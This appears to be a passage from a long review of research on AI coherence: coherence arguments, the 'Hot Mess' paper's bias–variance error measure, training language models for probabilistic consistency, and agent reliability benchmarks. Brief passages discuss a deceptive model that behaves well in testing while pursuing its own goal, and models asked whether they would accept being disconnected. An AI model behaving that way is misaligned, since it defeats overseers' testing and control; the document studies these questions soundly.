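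Training can leave serious errors in a capable system. The Go program KataGo kept misjudging large rings of stones because its opponents in self-play never exploited the mistake. Training can even favour inconsistency. If formal texts tend to call a painting a forgery and informal texts tend to call it genuine, a text predictor lowers its log loss by doing the same.

Omohundro expects more from an AI that can rewrite its own program. It would look for all its vulnerabilities, including ones nobody has exploited yet, and would have an incentive to remove them all if this did not cost too much. Suppose a contradiction costs an agent $5 whenever it comes up, and it comes up once in a million decisions. Over ten million decisions the agent will lose about $50, so it should not spend $100 on finding and fixing the problem. If a hostile trader learns to trigger the contradiction at will, fixing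 it becomes worthwhile. Even detecting a contradiction in a large set of connected beliefs can take an impractical amount of computation.

*AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's argument, says that an AI will not necessarily be driven to become an expected utility maximiser, even if every agent that isn't one is exploitable in some circumstances. Omohundro accepts that real agents can only be approximately rational.

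Yudkowsky also accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argues that this may make no difference to us, because we should expect a powerful AI to look coherent if its remaining inconsistencies are too subtle for us to notice. This may be true of some systems, but it was not true of KataGo, because human experts could exploit its weakness once another program had exposed it.

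A more modest defence of coherence arguments is that they identify a pressure, not a guaranteed result. The researcher Rohin Shah and others have denied that these arguments show that advanced AI will be goal-directed, meaning that it will consistently do whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. Almost any behaviour maximises some utility function if utility can depend on the whole course of events. For example, the traveller who goes from Memphis to Chicago to New York and back may simply enjoy the trip. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that there is still a force towards goal-directedness. This seems plausible for goals that an agent pursues often and at high stakes. How strongly the force affects a real system depends on how much the system loses through each inconsistency and how hard the inconsistency is to find.

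The online post *Contra “Strong Coherence”* doubts that systems will end up with a single fixed utility function as they become more capable. It points out that humans, the most intelligent animals we know of, do not behave as if they had one. Fear, play, friendship and love probably evolved because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but people value them for their own sake and to different degrees in different situations. The post predicts that powerful AI systems will also have values like this, and calls for experiments to test whether systems become more coherent when they are trained for longer or made larger. It describes all this as low-confidence speculation.

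One commenter accepted most of this picture but thought agents would still resolve the inconsistencies they noticed among the things they cared about. Such an agent would not want to become a global utility maximiser, because that would mean giving up some of its current values. Another argued that an agent with changeable values could still build a separate system with a fixed goal, such as a program that generates plans and always picks the one that scores highest. The post's author replied that nobody knows how to design a competent system of that kind, and the commenter answered that future AI systems might work it out.

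### Separating steady errors from variable ones

These arguments concern systems that do not exist yet. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of existing language models that address the related question of whether a more capable model's mistakes look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like a "hot mess" of unconnected failures.

Their method divides a model's total error into two parts. Squared bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its separate attempts differ from that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its attempts vary but are right on average.

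The programming tasks give the simplest case. An automatic test either passes or fails the model's code, and we can score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. If the code passes in a share p of the model's attempts, the average squared error is 1 − p, and it divides as follows:

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is squared bias and the second is variance. If the code passes a test in 12 of 30 attempts, p is 0.4, the error is 0.6, squared bias is 0.36, and variance is 0.24. Error-incoherence is 0.24/0.6, or 0.4. For any single test, it equals the pass rate, p.

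A model's error-incoherence can therefore rise without the model becoming less reliable. If the pass rate on this test goes up from 0.4 to 0.8, the error falls from 0.6 to 0.2 while error-incoherence doubles. The same can happen across a set of tasks. Suppose a new model reduces squared bias from 0.30 to 0.04 and variance from 0.10 to 0.06. Total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10, but error-incoherence rises from 0.10/0.40 = 0.25 to 0.06/0.10 = 0.60.

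Error-incoherence also differs from incoherence in the sense of de Finetti or of von Neumann and Morgenstern. A model that always gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance is incoherent in de Finetti's sense but shows no variance. Error-incoherence is closer to a measure of how inconsistent a model's errors are across repeated attempts.

### Models, tasks and sampling

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested models that were current at the time: Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models of different sizes. The tasks included multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), 500 real programming problems from SWE-bench Verified, and questions about behaviour relevant to safety, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected.

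The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they tried ten different sets of solved examples before each question and sampled three answers with each set. The variance on these tests therefore reflects both the model's sensitivity to the examples and the randomness in its answers.

On the multiple-choice tests, the researchers usually asked Sonnet and OpenAI's models for a probability for each option, so that a model could show uncertainty instead of guessing. The main measure for these tests replaces squared distances with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The Brier score gave similar results. They also posed the safety questions without answer options. These versions had no right answer from which to measure bias, so the researchers converted the written replies into lists of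 numbers representing their meaning and measured how much those lists varied.

### Longer reasoning and more actions

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, and divided them into groups of equal size. Their clearest result was that error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning in all the models they tested. It also rose with the number of actions a model took in the programming tasks, and replies to the open-ended safety questions generally varied more as reasoning got longer. On GPQA, the relationship between reasoning length and error-incoherence was almost the same for Qwen3 models of every size, although the larger ones got more questions right.

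Part of this is unsurprising, because models reason longer about harder questions. To reduce the effect of difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence on both GPQA and SWE-bench, even though the two halves were about equally accurate.

This comparison rules out the simplest explanation, that the long attempts came from harder questions, but it does not show that longer reasoning causes the variation. A short argument may lead naturally to only one or two of the four options, while a long one can be made to lead to any of them. The longer attempts would then vary more because of how the question is built. A model may also reason for longer in attempts where its reasoning has already gone wrong.

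Giving the models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, made them more accurate and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. This reduction was much smaller than the difference between the naturally short and long attempts. The researchers suspect that a larger budget gives a model more chances to notice and correct its mistakes, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not published how their reasoning-budget settings work.

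When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a two-option safety question about being disconnected, it switched between the options on almost every attempt. They chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the data, but it does show that one answer to such a question can be a very poor predictor of the model's next answer.

### Larger models

The effect of size was mixed, as it had been in the studies of preferences. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model they tested, with 32 billion weights, reasoned about each one. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. As size increased, error-incoherence fell on the questions with the shortest reasoning and stayed level or rose on those with the longest, though the researchers describe the trend for the longest group as noisy.

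In every group, squared bias fell at a similar rate as models grew. Variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions than on the easy ones, so it made up more of the remaining error. Results on GPQA were similar. Of two other model families tested, Gemma 3 showed the same upward trend on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 did not. The length of a model's reasoning predicted its error-incoherence better than its size did.

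The formula for pass rates suggests why easy and hard tasks might differ. If a small model passes each of ten hard tests 10% of the time and a larger one passes each 50% of the time, error-incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.5 because the larger model passes more often. If the small model instead faces ten easier tests, and passes each of nine 90% of the time but always fails the tenth, its error-incoherence is 0.81/1.9, or about 0.43. A larger model that always passes those nine but still always fails the tenth has an error-incoherence of zero, because it fails the same test every time. The larger model is more reliable in both cases.

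Hägele and colleagues also include a small survey that co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein first published in 2023. Four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent goal explained their behaviour. Entities that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence. This is evidence about how eleven people see these entities, and coherence in this sense is not what error-incoherence measures. A commenter on *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* objected that AI systems arise very differently from humans and animals, so a pattern among living things may not extend to them.

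### A network that imitates an optimiser

When a language model fails, it is hard to tell whether it has the wrong goal or lacks skill. Hägele and colleagues therefore built a small artificial task with a simple, known goal. They wrote a program to find the lowest point of a function shaped like a four-dimensional bowl, about seven times as long in one direction as in another. At each step, the program moved a fixed distance in the steepest downhill direction.

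The researchers recorded 20,000 of the program's paths, each 4,096 steps long, and trained transformers on them to predict the digits of the next step from the digits of the current position. The transformers ranged in size from about 47,000 to 5 million weights. After training, each transformer took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, with every step beginning where its previous one had ended. Squared bias measured how far the average end point was from the bottom of the bowl, and variance measured how widely the individual end points were scattered around that average. The transformers always chose the most probable digit, so the scatter came from the different starting points and not from random sampling.

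Larger transformers ended up closer to the bottom, but their squared bias fell much faster than their variance, so a larger share of their remaining error came from variance. Error-incoherence also increased along each path. It levelled off sooner in the smaller transformers because they stopped making progress once they could no longer follow the right path.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that these networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. That describes the measurements fairly, but we can't infer from it how a network would behave if it had learned a wrong objective, since the training data always pointed towards the bottom of the bowl.

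### Averaging several attempts

Averaging several attempts can reduce error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the stated probabilities over groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as statistical theory predicts, and squared bias did not change. In the earlier example with a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.06, averaging six independent attempts would reduce the variance to 0.01. This would halve the total error, from 0.10 to 0.05, and reduce error-incoherence from 0.60 to 0.20.

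Averaging cannot correct a mistake that a model makes every time, which is why it barely improved the coherence of GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts. It is also hard to apply to actions such as deleting a database, which an agent can't repeat 32 times and average as it could with probability estimates. The researchers point out that when actions are irreversible, errors can build up across steps with no chance to correct them.

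### The dispute over what the results mean

In a blog post about the paper, the researchers suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still expect badly chosen training goals to cause trouble, because a capable model that is rewarded for the wrong thing will learn to do it consistently. They believe that none of their tasks rewarded the wrong thing.

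The post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, by RobertM, criticised both the paper's measurements and its conclusion. One complaint was that readers would take "incoherence", which the paper originally used without qualification, to mean confused or self-defeating behaviour, when the paper measured only a share of error. A co-author of the paper agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

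RobertM also objected that the ratio doesn't measure the amount of error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be extremely incoherent by this measure while making almost no mistakes, and it might still be dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be much better than the reverse. If such a model pursued a goal nobody had trained it to pursue, the goal would probably differ between copies of the model and change over time.

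They disagreed about size as well. RobertM read most of the experiments as showing that larger models were equally or less incoherent, and noted that Gemma's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of MMLU questions. Sohl-Dickstein saw incoherence clearly rising with size in two of three settings (the survey and the artificial optimiser) and a mixed result in the third, but accepted that the relationship is complex and said that the effect of longer tasks was far more robust. The mixed result deserves the most weight, because the survey and the optimiser are the settings least like a language model performing a task.

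A more basic problem is that bias in these tests can come from a lack of ability or knowledge rather than a wrong goal. RobertM pointed out that the small transformers had no wrong goal and missed the bottom of the bowl because they were not good enough at following the path. Similarly, if a model fails a physics question on every attempt because it does not know the physics, its error is all bias even though it is not pursuing anything. Lower bias in larger models may therefore only mean that they know more. One commenter still saw the optimiser result as some evidence that networks learn the right target before they become good at reaching targets in general.

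The same commenter gave the best argument for the paper's relevance to safety. Some researchers fear that AI systems will become very good at achieving goals in new situations before they reliably have the right goals. Such a system should fail consistently, because it would be good at achieving whatever goals it has. If a system's failures in new situations vary from one attempt to the next, that is some evidence that it is not this kind of system. The commenter thought the evidence was weak but welcomed having any way to study the question.

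RobertM replied that the tests would miss the most worrying case, a model that behaves well during testing and pursues its own goal the rest of the time. Sohl-Dickstein had said that a deceptive model fits the framework easily, as a system with high bias. He is right if the measurements include the situations in which the model misbehaves. Otherwise, the measured errors will be ordinary mistakes, which may well vary from attempt to attempt.

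Sohl-Dickstein also defended extrapolating from small experiments to much more capable systems. Trends in how a model's total error falls with its size have often held from toy systems up to intelligent ones, and Sohl-Dickstein trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. But while developers work hard to reduce total error, Sohl-Dickstein notes that they do not try to control how it divides into bias and variance, so that division could change when training methods change.

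A system could become less coherent and more dangerous at the same time if its total capability grew enough. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein has suggested that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. By that rule, a system with a capability of 10 that applies half of it coherently is more effective than one with a capability of 4 that applies 90% (5 versus 3.6).

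The measure may also combine failures that need different remedies. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* describes an agent that loses track of an instruction over a long task, one that never looks for information it needs, and one that has all the information and still makes the wrong choice. Its author expects that forgotten instructions explain most of the increase with length, and proposes testing this by repeating the instruction just before the decision to see whether the failure disappears. The post reports no results.

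## Can consistency be trained or built in?

Ordinary training does not compare a model's answers to different questions, and more capable models still contradict themselves. Developers could measure how badly a group of answers conflict and train the model to reduce that conflict.

### A penalty for incoherence

Andrews proposes a way to train consistency without knowing any correct answers. A program generates questions with known logical links, such as whether it will rain tomorrow in Boston, in New York, and in both. The model gives a probability for each. The program then calculates the arbitrage profit, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. The program can include several wordings of the same question, and a second model can search for questions likely to expose contradictions.

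Training changes a model in small steps, so a useful penalty has to respond to small changes in the answers. The arbitrage profit meets this requirement. In the example of 60% for rain and 60% for no rain, lowering one answer to 59% reduces the profit from 0.10 to 0.095. For purchases, Andrews uses one minus Afriat's index as the penalty. The index misses borderline violations, but Andrews proves that these have zero probability if the program draws its prices at random from a continuous range.

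A third penalty tests beliefs and preferences together, using a 2015 theorem by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. Suppose a model can buy tickets that pay $1 if it rains tomorrow and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry. When both cost 40 cents, it buys six rain tickets and four dry ones. When rain tickets cost 30 cents and dry ones 60, it buys five rain tickets and six dry ones. These purchases satisfy GARP, because the second basket would have cost $4.40 at the first prices, more than the $4.00 the model spent. But if the model doesn't seek risk and values a dollar equally in either weather, no single belief about the weather fits both purchases. The first makes sense only if rain is at least as likely as dry weather, and the second only if dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain.

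A penalty of zero means that a single set of probabilities, a single utility function, or both together could have produced every answer in the test. The model may still be inconsistent on other questions, and its probabilities may be inaccurate or its goals bad. Andrews therefore proposes using the penalty alongside other training, but reports no training runs. Developers also have to choose carefully which norm to enforce. Penalizing departures from expected utility would discourage a model from preferring known risks to unknown ones, a preference some people might want it to have.

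### Training against a bettor

In single-author work, Dragonevskiy tested a similar idea on models with at most 7 billion weights. In the first experiment, control runs trained Qwen2.5-1.5B only to answer simple factual questions correctly. Other runs added a penalty equal to the largest profit a bettor could make by betting on a claim and its negation, or on one claim in two formats (a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English). This profit is |p + p′ − 1|/2 for a negation and |p − p′|/2 for two formats, where p and p′ are the model's two credences.

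The table shows the results on new claims and the results of a second experiment that added a calibration term. "Chains" are questions that require combining several comparisons, such as who is taller than whom.

| Training | Runs | Median profit, negation | Mean profit, two formats | Facts correct | Chains correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 4 | 0.331 | 0.094 | 86% | 95% |
| Facts and penalty | 4 | 0.003 | 0.043 | 79% | 70% |
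| Facts only (second experiment) | 10 | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% | 94% |
| Facts, penalty and calibration | 10 | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% | 91% |

In the first experiment, the penalty cut the profit on negations about a hundredfold, but half the runs collapsed. The models' answers on chains were no better than chance. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. In one, the model gave every claim a credence of 0.5. In the other, it gave extreme credences that were consistent with one another but had little relation to whether the claims were true. A bettor can't profit on negations in either case, because the credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1 (0.5 + 0.5 or 1 + 0).

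The calibration term is the squared error of each credence, as in the Brier score. Dragonevskiy applied it to claims with known answers and left out claims about invented people and objects, for which 0.5 is an honest credence. Eight of the ten runs then met the standard for stability, and one of the other two narrowly missed it. The calibration term may not account for all of the improvement, because this experiment also used a smaller penalty and kept the best version of the model from each run. The term also requires correct answers, and Andrews's penalty was meant to work without them.

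A further test used the calibration term without the betting penalty. The profit on negations still fell, from 0.282 to 0.118, because training "it is raining" towards 1 and "it is not raining" towards 0 already pushes their sum towards 1. Some of the improvement on negations therefore came from learning the facts. The profit across formats did not fall, so the improvement there came from the betting penalty.

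A formula supplied the best bets in these experiments, but in ordinary text nobody lists which claims are linked. Dragonevskiy therefore trained a small network to find the bets. The network divided its stake among four real opportunities and four decoys that paired unrelated claims, and learned to put 75% on the real ones. Models trained against this network became about as coherent as those trained against the formula, but got only 73.5% of chains right on average.

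The method transferred only partly to Qwen2.5-7B. The profit on negations fell from 0.118 to zero, but that across formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030, just short of the target of halving it. One of the four runs collapsed and got only 51% of facts right. Two other settings of the penalty and calibration term produced no collapse, though Dragonevskiy tried each only twice. On Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family, five of six runs were stable and accuracy rose slightly.

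### Why extreme confidence can look like coherence

Before any of this training, Qwen2.5-7B looked almost perfectly coherent. Its median profit on Dragonevskiy's main tests was 0.0001, compared with 0.024 for the 1.5B model. But the 7B model was close to certain about nearly everything, including claims about invented objects.

High confidence can hide a model's inconsistency for the same reason that the order of options matters mainly in close decisions. A rewording that raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 73% when the model is undecided would raise it only from 99.91% to 99.97% when the model is nearly certain, so a bettor could gain almost nothing from the inconsistency.

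When a confident model does change its answer, the contradiction is large. Dragonevskiy sorted the bets by topic and found that Qwen2.5-7B's median profit, which could be at most 0.5, was zero for capital cities, 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers. The model gave near-certain answers that contradicted each other on facts it had not learned, and the median over all topics did not show this.

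SmolLM3-3B was much more confident about real things than invented ones, so extreme confidence is not inevitable in small models. Dragonevskiy suspects that the Qwen family's later training caused it. A coherence score is therefore hard to interpret without also measuring the model's confidence and, where the answers are known, its accuracy.

### Imitating a Bayesian reasoner

Developers can give a model a coherent reasoner to copy instead of penalising contradictions. Qiu, Sha and colleagues did this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), using a game about booking flights. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the assistant must infer from the user's choices how much each feature matters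 to them.

There were only 624 possible users, so a program could apply Bayes' rule exactly. By the final round it recommended the right flight 81% of the time. Gemma 2 9B was right 37% of the time, barely better than a random choice, and did not improve between the first round and the last. Fine-tuning the model on records of the Bayesian program playing the game raised its final accuracy to 76%, while fine-tuning it on the correct recommendations raised its accuracy only to 61%.

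The Bayesian program often guessed wrong, especially in early rounds, yet training on its guesses improved the model more than training on the right answers. A likely reason is that the right answer in the first round depends on preferences the model can't know yet. The program's guess depends only on the evidence so far, so a model that learns to predict it has to learn how to use that evidence.

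The skill partly transferred to other tasks. In a similar game about hotels, Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66%. On a shopping task with real products and written descriptions, it rose from 54% to 73%, although fine-tuning directly on the shopping task worked better. All these tasks involve inferring what someone likes from their choices, so the results don't show that the model would update correctly on other kinds of evidence, such as medical evidence.

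Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the same models more closely in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*. The Gemma model trained to copy the Bayesian program chose the same flight as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either. When three of the user's choices were random, both models agreed with the program less often.

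The researchers also trained simple decoders to read the models' estimates of the user's preferences from their internal activity. The decoders recovered these estimates from the middle layers, and did so more accurately in the model that had copied the program. When the researchers altered the estimates, that model's recommendations partly changed to match. So the fine-tuning seems to have taught it something like beliefs, which it uses to make recommendations, though no single layer or token accounted for the whole effect.

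### Rewarding accurate forecasts and stable answers

Nobody can write an exact Bayesian program for most questions about world events, but a model can be trained on the outcomes once they are known. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. The model gave one answer and a probability q that it was right. Part of its reward was 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer was right and −q² if it was wrong.

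If an answer has a true chance p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is 2pq − q². This is highest when q = p, so the reward favors honest confidence, but the highest value is only p². For a guess with a 10% chance of being right, that is 0.01, hardly better than the zero a model gets for saying "Unknown" with no confidence. A model trained on this reward alone gave that answer on about 40% of questions. Adding one point for each correct answer raises the expected reward for the same guess to 0.11. With this change, the model said "Unknown" on only about 4% of questions and became more accurate.

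Chandak and colleagues then ran the ten consistency checks designed by Paleka and colleagues. Rewarding accuracy had made the model somewhat more coherent overall. The average arbitrage violation fell from 0.031 to 0.026, about 15%, and a second measure of violations fell by 4%. (The paper's main text gives 44% and 19%, but the results for the individual checks average to the smaller figures.) The violation on questions about "A and B" fell by 75%, but it rose by 46% on the simplest check, which covers a claim and its negation.

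In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained for a different kind of stability. They had a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. Those answers contain no new information about the question, so the model's probabilities should not drift on average. This requirement is called the martingale property, and the ideal coin forecasts described earlier meet it. According to *Everything Is Prediction*, language models meet it only in part. Suppose a model gives answer A a 60% chance, but would give it 90% after answering A and 30% after answering anything else. Its average probability for A after one answer is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, so its own answers make it more confident in A on average.

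Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones, which again does not require knowing the correct answers. The drift became much smaller on the set of questions used for training and on two other sets. Putting five previously sampled answers in the prompt reduced it further.

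Accuracy hardly changed compared with asking the original model once. With five sampled answers in the prompt, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy shrank on all three sets, for example from 0.107 to 0.067 on one about common sense. With only one sampled answer, the gap grew on two of the three. Kim and colleagues warn that their method stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not those beliefs are true.

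### Does trained consistency extend to untested patterns?

*Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023) reported an early sign that consistency might be trainable. Betz and Richardson trained small language models on artificial texts and then on texts the models had generated themselves. The models' degrees of belief gradually became more coherent, even though the training did not penalise contradictions.

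The penalty had used the phrase "it is not the case that", and one of Dragonevskiy's tests replaced it with "it is false that". The trained Phi model's median profit on the new phrase was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 for the control. That is a large improvement, but the profit on the familiar phrase was about 700 times smaller still, so some of what the model had learned was tied to the wording.

Another test used three linked claims, such as "A is older than B", "B is older than C" and "A is older than C". The bettor had never bet on groups of three, so Dragonevskiy expected no improvement. But the average profit fell from 0.0036 in the original model to 0.0015. In the control runs, it rose to 0.020, so training on facts alone had made the model less coherent on a pattern the training didn't cover. In the first experiment, the penalty did not clearly improve results on claims of the form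 "A and B".

The benefits often extend to questions that resemble the training questions, but developers can't assume they will. The same training made Chandak and colleagues' model better at conjunctions and worse at negations. Kim and colleagues prove that drift stays small if the mismatch between early and later probabilities is small enough, but they extend this to new questions only on average, and only if the questions come from the same source. Neither result covers a user who searches for exceptions, and such a search can succeed. The Go program KataGo learned to defend against every ring attack it trained on but still lost to new ones.

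### Building consistency into a network

A developer can rule out some contradictions by design. A system could use its network to estimate only the probability of rain, then subtract that from 1 to get the probability of no rain. The two would always sum to 1, provided the system treats "tomorrow will be dry" as meaning the same as "no rain". Similarly, the transformer without position markers ignored the order of coin tosses because its design gave it no way to detect it.

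*Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (Li, Kratsios and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to logic. Its network produces circuits of gates that each take two true-or-false inputs and give one true-or-false output. Training adjusts the probabilities of the gates and connections. Whatever the weights are, the result is a valid logical circuit that a person can inspect step by step. In an ordinary network that learned the same tasks about equally well, only around 10% of the internal units behaved like true-or-false values.

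The circuit is guaranteed to have a valid form, but it can still compute the wrong function, such as "A or B" when the task calls for "A and B". Li and colleagues prove that for any true-or-false function, some setting of the weights produces a correct circuit with a probability as close to 1 as desired, but training still has to find that setting. Their experiments involved completing truth tables, which is far simpler than answering questions in English.

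### Correcting answers from outside

Other remedies don't change the model's weights. One is to have the model answer a question several times and choose the most common answer, which reduces random errors. If a model picks the right one of two answers 60% of the time, the majority of 11 independent attempts will be right about 75% of the time, using 11 times the computation. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 25% of the time, so voting makes consistent errors worse. The attempts also need to be separate. When Kim and colleagues had the original Llama model answer common-sense questions repeatedly in one response, its accuracy was 50%, compared with 78% when it was asked once.

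Voting can even create contradictions. Suppose a model is asked three times whether a contract is valid, whether the defendant broke it, and whether both are true. The first set of answers is yes, yes, yes. The second is yes, no, no, and the third is no, yes, no. Each set is consistent, but the majority answers are that the contract is valid, that the defendant broke it, and that these are not both true. Averaging the probabilities from each attempt avoids this, because an average of coherent probabilities is always coherent.

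Reconciliation replaces a set of conflicting credences with the nearest coherent set. This removes every contradiction among the answers it covers. However, somebody has to collect those answers and identify the links between them, and exact reconciliation becomes impractical for large sets. Dragonevskiy tried it without any training on 206 pairs of claims. The share of correct answers rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs that worded the same claim differently.

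That fall is compatible with the proof that moving to the nearest coherent credences always reduces the squared error, because a yes-or-no score counts only which side of 50% a credence is on. Suppose a claim is true and a model gives it 0.55 in one wording and 0.35 in another. Reconciliation changes both to 0.45. The total squared error falls from 0.625 to 0.605, but the number of right answers also falls, from one to zero.

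A system can also decline to answer when it is unsure. Chandak and colleagues suggest replacing any answer with a probability below 10% with "I do not know". This removes some wild guesses but also leaves questions unanswered, including some that the model would have got right. It works only if low-confidence answers are more likely to be wrong, which is why better calibration helps. It would not have caught Qwen2.5-7B's contradictory answers about rivers, which the model gave with near certainty. Dragonevskiy proposes that a system also decline whenever a bettor finds a way to make a sure profit from its answers to related questions. That would catch those contradictions, but the system would have to answer several extra questions each time, and it would still miss errors that are consistent with one another.

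The last option is to have the network describe a problem and let an exact program solve it. Qiu and colleagues asked their models to rate how much a user cared about each feature of a flight, and a program calculated the recommendation from these ratings. This generally worked better than asking the models for a recommendation directly. The program prevents calculation errors, but it can't correct a wrong rating. Someone also has to write the program, and Qiu and colleagues could not specify an exact Bayesian model for the shopping task because there were too many possible preferences. The program's assumptions can also be false. With real people, whose choices didn't always match their stated preferences, the fine-tuned language models recommended flights more accurately than the exact Bayesian program.

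For mathematics and software, the exact program can be a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Bad proofs from the network then waste time but don't produce false theorems. However, the checker verifies only the formal statement it is given. Suppose a company wants proof that a program never deletes a customer's file without permission, but the network's formal statement covers only one of the program's two delete commands. The checker will correctly accept a valid proof of that statement, but the other command may still delete a file without permission.

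## What goes wrong when people rely on a system to be consistent?

Most AI systems have no proof checker behind them, so people decide how far to rely on a system from how often it has succeeded. A success rate doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Suppose a company tests two AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a web browser or a database, on ten kinds of task. The first agent always succeeds at nine kinds and always fails at the tenth, while the second succeeds 90% of the time at each kind, so both have an average success rate of 90%.

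The company can rely on the first agent if it gives the tenth kind of task to a person. Handing off one kind of task doesn't make the second agent reliable, because any run might fail. If a job takes eight successful runs in a row, the second agent will complete it only 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of the time.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures this difference with a score called outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, its score for that task is

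(2p − 1)².

This score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first agent's average score across tasks is 1, and the second's is 0.8² = 0.64.

With only a few runs per task, measured scores come out too high. For K runs, the expected score is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K. The researchers used five runs, so an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score about 0.2 instead of 0, and the second agent would score about 0.71.

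### Accuracy has improved faster than reliability

The same researchers, a group at Princeton University, wanted to judge AI agents as engineers judge aircraft and nuclear reactors. They divided reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency is how similar an agent's repeated runs are in their results, actions and costs.
- Robustness is how well the agent keeps its accuracy when tools fail, data formats change or users reword their instructions.
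- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety is how rarely the agent breaks rules, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is reported separately, because an agent could have a good average and still cause a catastrophe once in a hundred runs.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the rest contained errors. On the leaderboard of Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

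The two ranges aren't directly comparable. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, largely because it fails at the same tasks every time, and the most accurate has 0.85. A weak agent can therefore start with a high consistency score, which leaves little room for improvement. The results for particular abilities are more informative. Most agents performed well when tools crashed, but several did much worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

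Those two were among the newest models on the leaderboard in late November 2026, but their developers had already released stronger ones. The gap persists in at least one of the stronger models, OpenAI's Astra 6.2, which had mixed results on about a third of the office tasks described earlier.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say in *New Paper* that they might be wrong about the importance of this gap, because reliability may stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. They think this would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for agents that work alone where mistakes are serious, and they doubt that language models are on track to reach it. An agent that handles 1,000 refunds a day would make ten mistakes a day at 99% accuracy and one every hundred days at 99.999%. They also point out that reliability would reach 100% in about three years if it kept rising in a straight line, but they don't expect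 this because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

### From observed successes to untested tasks

Someone who has seen an agent succeed still has to guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, they left their estimate unchanged. Their revisions followed regular patterns that BERT, a small language model, learned to predict. BERT predicted that people would revise more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

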